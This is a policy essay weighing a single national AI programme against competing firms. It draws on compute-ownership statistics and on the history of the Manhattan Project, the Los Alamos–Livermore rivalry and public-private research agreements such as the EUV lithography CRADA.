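# Should a state merge AI research and computing into one national programme or rely on competing firms? Lessons from national laboratories and other public-private projects

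## What can be pooled, and who holds AI computing power now

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). They buy or rent the chips, hire the researchers, choose what to train and when to release it, and keep most of their methods secret from one another. Governments, meanwhile, have come to treat AI as a strategic technology, as they did nuclear physics in the 1940s and computer chips in the 1980s. A state can gather money, machines and scientists into one national programme under a single leadership, or it can leave the work to rival firms and steer them with contracts, subsidies and law. Most of what governments did with earlier technologies fell between these two options.

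Much of the argument concerns *compute*, the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.3. A *frontier developer* is a firm that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. (Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also applies the term to less wealthy developers whose models still compete worldwide, including the leading Chinese laboratories.) Several of these firms are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A *private silo* is a firm that develops AI with its own compute and staff and keeps its methods and results from rivals. *Consolidation*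 means placing several organisations' compute, researchers or decisions under one authority.

### Four things a state can pool

"Merging" AI development could mean pooling any of four things, and a state could pool one without the others.

Ownership of assets is the most obvious thing a state can pool, meaning legal title to chips, data centres, power plants, company shares and trained models. A state gets it by building, buying or seizing the assets.

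Pooling computing power means pooling the use of chips, regardless of who owns them. Owners can rent time on their machines to others, including governments.

Research knowledge covers training methods, data, test results and what has not worked. Much of it has never been written down, so a state that wants to pool it usually has to bring researchers from different organisations together in person, or at least let them talk to each other.

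Command is the authority to decide what to build, in what order, who may use it and when to stop.

A recent American rule shows how all four can be divided among different parties. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule on rented compute. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. At such a data centre in Malaysia, for example, a cloud company owns the chips, a Chinese developer uses them and keeps what it learns, and officials in Washington decide whether the site may have more. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals of this kind supply roughly a fifth of China's compute. Officials can use licences to stop work but not to direct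 research, and ChinaTalk doubted that the Commerce Department would enforce the rule at all.

### From independent firms to nationalisation

A government that wants a particular thing built needs a closer relationship than a licence, and it has several to choose from.

When firms are independent, the state only regulates them and buys from them. The firms own the assets, pay for the work, direct it and see the results.

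Under a subsidy, the state pays part of a firm's costs through grants, tax credits, cheap loans or access to chips, and the firm keeps its property and most of its freedom. "Public compute", a term Davies and Vipra (2025) use in their work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, often works this way. The government pays to give chosen groups access to computing power, sometimes as hardware and sometimes as vouchers for a private cloud service.

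In a public-private partnership, the government and one or more firms share the costs, work or results of a project under a contract that sets out who gets what. In the United States, a federal laboratory can do this through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which divides the rights to whatever the joint work produces. The Genesis Mission, which has brought US national laboratories and AI companies together since 2025, is a current example in AI.

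In a research consortium, competing firms jointly fund research and share the results while still competing on products. Governments often contribute money too. The members pool knowledge, usually only knowledge that none of them expects to use to win customers.

In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment and funds the work, but a university or company employs the scientists and runs the laboratory under contract. Most of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy work this way.

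Under full nationalisation, the state takes over the firms' assets, compute and decisions, and the researchers work for a public body. This does not necessarily pool knowledge, because a government that fears spies can still forbid teams to tell each other what they are doing.

A consortium of private companies may share more research than a wholly state-owned programme does, so arrangements further down the list are not necessarily more consolidated. It is more useful to ask of each arrangement who owned the assets, who paid, who directed the work and who could see the results.

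### Who owns the chips

In January 2019 the leading AI supercomputer in the world was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Colossus's hardware cost about $7 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which collected data on some 500 systems, found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities kept building, but the performance of their leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading industrial systems.

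Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus, with chips suited to AI, that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. They used public sources, such as company announcements and supercomputer rankings, and estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. They still think the overall distribution is representative. If it isn't, it probably understates the private share, because publicly funded laboratories tend to announce their machines, while Google, which has one of the largest fleets, publicises little about where it deploys its own chips.

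A second dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), uses chip sales to track who owns AI computing power. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. These five are known as hyperscalers, and all except Meta rent computing power to other firms. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

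The 71% and the 80% measure different things, so the nine-point gap between them is not the share owned by other companies. The chip-sales count, which gives the 71%, has no category for governments. The remaining 29% includes public owners along with smaller cloud companies, xAI and every Chinese buyer, and Epoch AI warns that the "China" category does not mean the Chinese state. Nobody has published governments' share of this wider count.

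The ownership series also stops at the end of 2025. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that, as of July 2026, some 60 very large sites, finished or under construction, totalled about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of around 44 million, compared with roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The latest count of owners may therefore omit more than half of today's AI compute.

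Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a newer estimate, from October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Location matters for electricity and law, but it is weak evidence of who controls the chips. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), which compares 47 countries and territories, points out that a government does not control an activity merely because it happens on its soil or the firm is headquartered there.

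### Who uses them

AI chips mostly belong to firms other than those a state would think of merging to consolidate AGI research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. A government that merged OpenAI with Anthropic would acquire their research staff, models and rental contracts, but the cloud providers would still own most of the hardware.

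Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller developers' models, and AI for fields like biology and robotics. These estimates are tentative, and the five developers' share is probably rising, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Frontier developers also rent compute from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, the original Memphis data centre, from xAI, without the two companies sharing any research.

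AI laboratories may also be starting to own more of the hardware they use. According to the subtitle of *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026), published in November, they "are becoming hyperscalers". The more hardware they own, the more computing power a merger of these developers would combine.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, and American private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The hyperscalers' capital spending is larger still. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the same five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would match the government's twelve-year total in about eight days. Over the first nine months of the year their spending equalled 2.3% of US gross domestic product,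 a bigger effort than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, though some of the money went abroad. A state that wanted to own the assets would have to find sums on that scale every year, or take over companies that already spend them. Sharing compute, opening up research or gaining a say over decisions could cost far less.

### The general case for each side

One argument for pooling is that it avoids duplicated work. Competing firms each train their own models from scratch and keep their failures secret, so several groups of expensive researchers can spend months discovering that the same idea does not work. A single programme would need to discover this only once. It would also have more computing power. On Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, a merger of the five developers with the most compute would have had about three and a half times as much as the largest of them.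 But a merger provides that gain only once, and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025 without one. Added scale matters more to countries that start with less. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, which leaves 10% for everyone else. That is why the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. For a middle-sized country, the realistic alternative to pooling may be to rent computing power from the Americans or the Chinese.

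One argument for competing firms is that nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed. A single leadership tends to back one plan, whereas separate firms will try several, though they will duplicate some work. Epoch AI notes that even in 2023 it was not obvious that large language models would come to dominate the AI industry, so a planner who had consolidated the field a few years earlier could easily have bet on something else. Competition also holds down costs, because a firm that overspends can lose customers to a rival, while a single national programme has nothing to compare its spending with. This discipline looks rather weak at present, since Understanding AI finds that four of the five hyperscalers now invest more than their operations bring in. Competition also disperses power, which matters a great deal if AGI turns out to be as powerful as its developers expect,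 because whoever controlled the only programme would control AGI too. But five companies already hold 71% of the world's AI compute, and ownership is more concentrated than it was in 2024. The choice is therefore partly between a few private owners who answer to shareholders and one public owner, which in some countries answers to voters and in others to almost no one.

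## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946: one command, many contractors

The American Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Supporters of a single national AI programme often cite it as their model. The US government owned the factories, paid for everything and set the goal and the deadline. But companies and universities employed most of the people and did most of the design work. They pursued several competing methods at once until late in the war.

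### How the Army took charge

American research on atomic energy was scattered at first. In 1939 and 1940 physicists did most of it in university laboratories with money from private foundations, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. The government's first contribution was $6,000, in February 1940. In June 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development under Vannevar Bush, a science administrator who reported directly to the president. That summer a British committee codenamed MAUD concluded that a bomb was possible in about two years. Making one would take enormous factories, so Bush turned to the Army's Corps of Engineers to build them.

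The project went badly at first. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 under Colonel James Marshall, who put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. Nobody had the authority to settle such disagreements between the Army and Bush's office. In September the Army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating for scarce wartime materials. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make coils for the project's magnets.

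Groves answered to a small committee from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. His main contribution was to force decisions. In October 1942 he gave scientists in Chicago one week to settle on a reactor design. He told them that a wrong decision was better than none, and that if no design stood out they should pursue more than one, because time mattered more than money. But his control was far from complete. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, decided without telling Groves to build the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports field in the city.

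By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, and at its peak it employed some 130,000 people. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) starts from a slightly lower figure and puts the cost at $27 billion in today's money. In its most expensive year the project took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (Stine, 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). The hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 has been almost six times as large a share, so a government that spent the same share today as the Manhattan Project did in that year would be a fairly small investor in AI.

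### One dollar over costs

Groves hired companies to build and run nearly everything. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the engineering firm Stone & Webster built one of the uranium plants and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, operated it. The chemical company Union Carbide ran another. DuPont, also a chemical company, designed, built and operated the plutonium factory at Hanford in Washington state. The University of California supplied staff and materials for Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs.

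Groves planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists as commissioned officers. Several of the people Oppenheimer most wanted objected, because they thought a chain of command was a poor way to settle scientific questions. Groves had to promise in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never militarised it. Even in wartime, with the president's backing, the state had to bargain for researchers it could not easily replace.

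The project also had to bargain with companies. Under an ordinary fixed-price contract, a firm names a price and then keeps any saving or absorbs any overrun. No sensible company would have named a price for a plutonium factory in 1942. DuPont's engineers reviewed the research that autumn and reported that regular production might just be possible in 1945 if every assumption proved right, but that the odds were poor. Groves issued DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December, the day before the Chicago reactor achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

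The government used a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which it reimburses the firm's costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. Because the fee does not depend on spending, the firm earns nothing extra by either running up costs or saving money. The government carries almost all the financial risk.

DuPont set its fee at one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War for profiting from explosives, and its managers wanted to avoid the same criticism. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the firm also gave the government all patent rights from the work and said it would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In return, the government covered it against any losses or liabilities. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont did not receive its dollar until about 1950 because terminating the contract took so long.

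DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. The Chicago physicists resented this and complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. But the arrangement gave the project a second opinion, which it needed at least once. When the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, its power began to fall after a few hours, and by the next evening it had stopped. A form of xenon produced by the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont's engineers had installed many spare fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious, and these let the reactor run at enough power to overcome the xenon.

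DuPont left in October 1946, as it had promised, although the secretary of war pleaded with it to stay. The government owned Hanford outright, and every patent, but still had to find another company that could run the site.

### Five routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction a bomb needs. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than 1%, so separating them, or *enriching* the uranium, is very hard. The project's scientists knew four ways to try, and a fifth route that avoided the problem:

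- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers over and over. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily.
- A centrifuge spins the gas at high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules outwards.
- The electromagnetic method fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- In liquid thermal diffusion, a uranium compound sits between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter atoms collect near the hot wall and rise.
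- A reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it.

Nobody could tell which of the five methods would work, and the experts who tried were mostly wrong. The centrifuge got much of the early American money but was the only method that never reached production. The British MAUD committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the rest, including plutonium. By the autumn of 1942 the electromagnetic method looked so promising that the project's scientific committee considered relying on it alone, until James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, persuaded the members not to. Weeks later a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first again. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

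In May 1942 the committee could not pick a front-runner, so it sensibly recommended pushing four of the routes (all but thermal diffusion) towards production together. Scherer puts the expected cost at about $100 million per route. In November Groves and his superiors cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration. They sent gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the plutonium reactors straight to full-scale construction, without the pilot plants that manufacturers would normally build first.

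This caused problems later. The first electromagnetic units at Oak Ridge leaked, shorted out and had to shut down in December 1943. The half-mile-long gaseous diffusion plant was built before anyone had made a barrier good enough to use in it. By early 1944 Groves saw that neither plant was likely to produce enough bomb-grade uranium by itself.

The fix came from the Navy. Roosevelt had made the bomb an Army programme and ordered that the Navy stay out of its deliberations. The Navy had kept studying uranium for submarines anyway, and one of its scientists, Philip Abelson, was building a thermal diffusion plant in Philadelphia. Bush and Conant had heard about this work in 1942 and decided it would take too long, and a review in 1943 concluded that it could not replace gaseous diffusion. Both judgements were reasonable, but in April 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out to Groves that thermal diffusion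 could slightly enrich the uranium fed to the electromagnetic plant, which would then have less to do. Groves, who had not kept up with the Navy's research, ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's.

In the winter of 1944–45 Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, worked out a schedule for running the three uranium plants in sequence. The two diffusion plants did part of the enrichment and the electromagnetic plant finished it. Uranium from Oak Ridge went into the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and plutonium from Hanford went into the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

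The plutonium bomb had itself depended on a backup. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, but in July 1944 tests showed that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early. That left only implosion, which uses explosives to crush the plutonium inwards. A small group had been studying it while the laboratory concentrated on the gun.

### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

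Trying several routes at once can greatly raise the chance of success. If *n* independent routes each work with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five routes that each have a 40% chance, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Each extra route adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance of success from 40% to 64%, and the fifth only from 87% to 92%.

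This result depends heavily on the routes being independent, and real routes tend to share some causes of failure. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of an obstacle that would make all five routes fail, and that each route still has a 40% chance of success overall. Each must then have a 50% chance if the obstacle never appears. The probability that at least one works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 78%, and adding more routes that face the same obstacle could not raise it above 80%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, five would have the same 40% chance as one.

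In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had indicated, which made all the project's routes to a bomb less likely to deliver in time. Scherer points out that trials can also become more likely to succeed or fail together when one organisation runs them all and favours certain broad approaches. This is a real worry about a single national programme, but rival firms have the same problem if they all rely on the same technique.

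The number of routes worth funding depends on how damaging delay would be. The economist Richard Nelson worked on this question at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. His 1961 paper, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development*, gives the example, which Scherer retraces, of an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of being a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months.

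With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, it is $88 million and about 51 months, so a second prototype that looks wasteful saves both money and time. Building more than two costs more but saves further time. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, three prototypes are best, and if it costs $5 million, five are. In 1942 the Americans feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so a month was worth nearly any amount of money to them. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in turn, and stopping at the first good one, would cost about $80 million on average but take nearly 66 months. A government with time to spare should therefore do some of its experiments in sequence.

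Nelson concluded that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". His argument supports running several projects, whether they belong to rival firms or to one agency. The Manhattan Project pursued several routes under a single command. It also combined routes that had partly succeeded, which the formula leaves out because it counts each route as a success or a failure. The uranium plants were all partial successes, and Groves could order them to feed one another. Three competing companies would have had to negotiate that arrangement, and each would have had reasons to hold out.

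### Secrecy and the spies

Groves divided the work into compartments, so people generally knew only what their own jobs required. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Gosling argues that secrecy had an important advantage, because it let Groves make decisions without the usual political scrutiny as long as the White House supported him. But secrecy also forced the project to build on remote sites, made it harder to recruit labour and buy supplies, and constantly irritated the scientists.

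Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to make an exception at Los Alamos. The laboratory would be isolated from the outside world, but its scientists could exchange ideas freely so that they would catch one another's errors and work faster. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British contingent, was a Soviet agent who passed on atomic secrets from 1942 to 1949. Free discussion made his spying easier, but compartments elsewhere had not kept the secret either. Soviet intelligence was receiving reports from Fuchs and others by the summer of 1942, before Groves took over and almost three years before Harry Truman became president and was fully briefed in April 1945. Joseph Stalin barely reacted that July when Truman told him that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

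The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In September 1944, Bush and Conant had predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, arguing that a free country could not keep such a secret for long. Other countries' physicists could have worked out much of the science for themselves, so it is hard to say how much time spies saved the Soviet Union.

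### The state monopoly, 1946 to 1954

After the war the government had to decide who would own atomic technology in peacetime. Truman first backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful commission with a strong military presence. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it because they had accepted military control of research only as a wartime measure and wanted to discuss their work with colleagues again.

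Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge from January 1947. But the Act gave the government broader powers than Groves had needed during the war. The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and the plants that produced it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons. Information about how to make either was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private researcher had worked it out without government help. The Act also cut off most exchange of information with Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb, and Britain later built its own.

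The Commission still relied on contractors, including those at the sites that grew into national laboratories. In 1950 DuPont agreed to build it a new set of reactors in South Carolina, again for one dollar. But a company could not build a nuclear power station for itself, because it could own neither the reactor nor the fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under licence, apply for access to some of the secret data and patent civilian inventions. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and until 1964 it also owned the fuel in private reactors and leased it to their operators.

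## The US national laboratories: public ownership, private operation and deliberate rivalry

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories in 1947 and kept the Army's arrangement, in which the government owned the facilities and contractors ran them. The Department of Energy, which took over in the 1970s, still uses this arrangement for all its national laboratories except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which it runs itself. The laboratories now study particle physics, supercomputing and biology as well as nuclear weapons.

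### How a contractor-operated laboratory works

The government owns these laboratories, but the operators employ most of the people who work there. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), contractors at its laboratories and other sites employ about 100,000 people, while the Department employs about 14,000.

A winning bidder normally has to set up a separate company that only runs the site, with a guarantee from the parent. That company can accept outside work only where its contract allows. The Department sets these rules to control sensitive information and avoid conflicts of interest with the parent's other business. When the Department changes operator, most staff stay and move to the new employer, so it can replace the management without losing the scientists.

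The Department usually chooses operators by open competition, according to *Federal Research* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). When a contract runs out, officials either extend it or invite new bids, and for decades they mostly extended. The University of California had run Los Alamos since the 1940s and Livermore since 1952 when Congress, worried about security and management, ordered competitions for both in 2004–05. The National Academies' *Maintaining High Scientific Quality at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* found no sign that the quality of the science had played a part in that decision. The opening remarks at a Senate hearing held before the competitions (*Senate Hearing 108-97*) described the criteria for extending a contract or reopening it as "extremely vague".

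As it did with DuPont, the government reimburses the operator's costs and may add a fee. The operator does not have to advance the money, because the Treasury covers its cheques overnight. Officials first decide whether a laboratory's operator should receive a fee at all. If so, they cap it at 75% of what the same formula would allow for a factory's operator. They can tie the fee to performance and reward a good laboratory operator with extra years on its contract.

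The Department sets the subjects and overall objectives, assigns programme work, and oversees safety, security and accounting. The operator is supposed to decide how to do the work and whom to hire. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission compared the arrangement to a company and its branch offices. It insisted on full access to information about the contractor's performance, so the government can see results that the operator's commercial rivals cannot.

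### Why not use civil servants?

In 1946 the government had little choice but to hire contractors to run the laboratories, because neither the physicists nor the industrial engineers who built the bomb were government employees. Congress also wanted to reconcile a state monopoly on nuclear material with private enterprise, and management contracts were a way to do so. Later defenders of the model put more weight on flexibility. *Interim Report of the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories* (Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues, 2015) lists three intended advantages: keeping exceptionally skilled staff, moving resources quickly to new subjects, and borrowing good management from outside. An operator can hire and pay staff outside civil-service rules. That would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to employ AI researchers, whose market salaries are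 far above public pay scales.

The disadvantage is that the Department depends on people who know more about the work than its own officials do. Officials who cannot easily judge the science tend to check paperwork instead, which the laboratories have complained about for decades.

### A second weapons laboratory

After the war the Commission had one laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, Los Alamos. When the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller began lobbying for a rival laboratory that would pursue the hydrogen bomb harder. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, finds partisan and incomplete the traditional story that Teller and the Air Force defeated Oppenheimer and a complacent Commission. A second laboratory was fairly cheap to start because the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of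 California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, already had a site and a team. The site was a disused naval air station in Livermore, where a subsidiary of Standard Oil was building Lawrence's huge particle accelerator, which was meant to make plutonium. The team was a group of young Berkeley physicists who had just made a difficult measurement for a Los Alamos bomb test in the Pacific. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, later testified that the existence of this group had helped change their minds.

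Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a projected first-year budget of $600,000, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, failed, and one left its test tower bent but standing. Scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's own magazine, partly because newspapers had credited Livermore with the first hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos had developed.

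The Commission might well have closed the new laboratory if it had judged it on its first two years, but Livermore's designs began to work in 1955. The next year Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead less than a tenth the size of any comparable weapon, for use on a submarine-launched missile. The Navy gave Livermore the job in 1957 and took delivery of the first 16 warheads in July 1960. By the end of that decade Livermore had designed most of the warheads in the country's strategic stockpile.

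Los Alamos and Livermore had nearly identical missions but approached them differently. Francis (1995), in *Warhead Politics*, traces this to their incentives. The armed services wanted new weapons and Congress liked competition, but an informal rule barred the laboratories from duplicating each other's work. As the "second lab", Livermore had to offer something Los Alamos did not. This difference in approach made the two less likely to fail for the same reasons.

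Competition among the laboratories also suited American politics. A centrally controlled research system for national security seems more Soviet than American. Westwick's *The National Labs* (2003) explains this paradox by treating the laboratories as parts of a system that reflected American ideals of competition and decentralisation.

### What the rivalry produced and what it cost

Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) credits the competitions with much smaller and lighter warheads, which could fit on submarines, and with safety improvements such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. When a test went wrong, the laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw together. They could do this while competing because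 they had the same owner and neither could go bankrupt by helping the other.

Each laboratory could also check the other's claims. In the 1980s Livermore studies suggested that a nuclear explosion could power an X-ray laser able to shoot down missiles. Teller promoted the idea vigorously, and it became closely tied to President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. Los Alamos showed that the concept was infeasible. A single laboratory that had staked its reputation on the laser would probably have taken longer to reach that conclusion than a rival with good reason to look for flaws.

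One laboratory's review of the other's work could also be wrong. Near the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewers advised against building a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, because they wrongly concluded that it was unsafe, according to Washington Monthly. The magazine still judges the rivalry worthwhile because it brought the hydrogen bomb sooner. The smaller warheads are much better evidence of the rivalry's value, since Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb only two months after Livermore opened, which makes it doubtful that competition sped up the work.

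The main drawback of having two laboratories was that both needed work, and their customers were happy to supply it. FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* counts 77 warhead types from Los Alamos and 23 from Livermore, and a stockpile that peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. An older survey, *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, concludes that the competition stimulated both the growth and the variety of the stockpile, which included a nuclear bazooka, a nuclear torpedo and four kinds of atomic land mine. In Philosophy of Science Portal's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a repost of a New York Times article, Francis considers the rivalry between the laboratories as important as the rivalry with the Soviet Union. The effects of the two rivalries are hard to separate, because the armed services would have ordered many new weapons anyway.

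After the Cold War the case for two laboratories looked weaker. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, recommended moving much of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos. President Clinton kept both. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so a second team of designers was now one of the few ways to find out whether the first was wrong. Mello (2014), who runs a disarmament group in New Mexico, disagreed, telling a later commission that the two laboratories were largely redundant and that the duplication encouraged them to invent new missions.

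The laboratories have not had a full design competition since 1992, although in the 2000s they competed on paper to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead. Both teams produced innovative designs, but the organisers gave them no chance to criticise each other's ideas or answer objections before the final presentations. The National Academies found that this reduced the value of the exercise and left deep resentment.

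### How companies get access

Before 1980 the government normally owned any invention made with its money, and companies had little reason to develop something their competitors could also use. Congress changed this in stages. The Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980 made transferring technology to industry part of the federal laboratories' job. The Bayh-Dole Act of the same year let universities, non-profit organisations and small businesses own what they invented under federal contracts, although the Department of Energy could keep inventions from its weapons and naval propulsion programmes. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), but only for laboratories that the government ran itself. A 1989 law extended it to contractor-operated laboratories, which included nearly all of the Department's.

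Under a CRADA, the laboratory and its partner can both contribute staff, equipment and facilities. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot give the partner any. Each side generally owns what its own employees invent. The partner can also choose an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions within an agreed field, though the government keeps the right to use them for its own purposes. Both sides can keep data from the joint work confidential for up to five years. By law, laboratories must give preference to partners that will manufacture substantially in the United States.

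A company that only wants a job done can pay a laboratory to do it. The Department used to call this "work for others" and now calls it Strategic Partnership Projects. The customer defines the task, pays the full cost and can usually own the resulting inventions. The laboratory is not supposed to take work that private firms could do.

The third route is a user facility, such as a powerful X-ray source or a supercomputer, which outside researchers can apply to use. Expert reviewers choose among the proposals, and many facilities receive more requests than they have time for. Researchers who publish their results generally pay nothing, while a company that wants to keep its data secret pays the full cost. This arrangement lets users share equipment without having to share their findings.

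The laboratories had hundreds of CRADAs and similar agreements by 2015, but Cohon and colleagues found that support for such work varied considerably between laboratories. ITIF's *Turning the Page* describes the laboratories' connection to the market as weak, often by design.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The best-known CRADA helped to create the machines that now print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's H100. These lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. They use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of that used in the machines they were meant to replace. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and focus it with extremely smooth mirrors. Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley had relevant skills, partly from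 research on weapons and nuclear fusion.

Federal funding for the work dwindled in the mid-1990s, and Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In September 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD announced a joint company, EUV LLC, that would spend $250 million over three years on a CRADA with the three laboratories. Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later. The government owned the laboratories, but the chipmakers paid for the research and largely directed it. In return they got early access to the machines, and their company controlled licensing to the toolmakers that would build them. By 2001 the laboratories had a working prototype that could print full-sized chip patterns.

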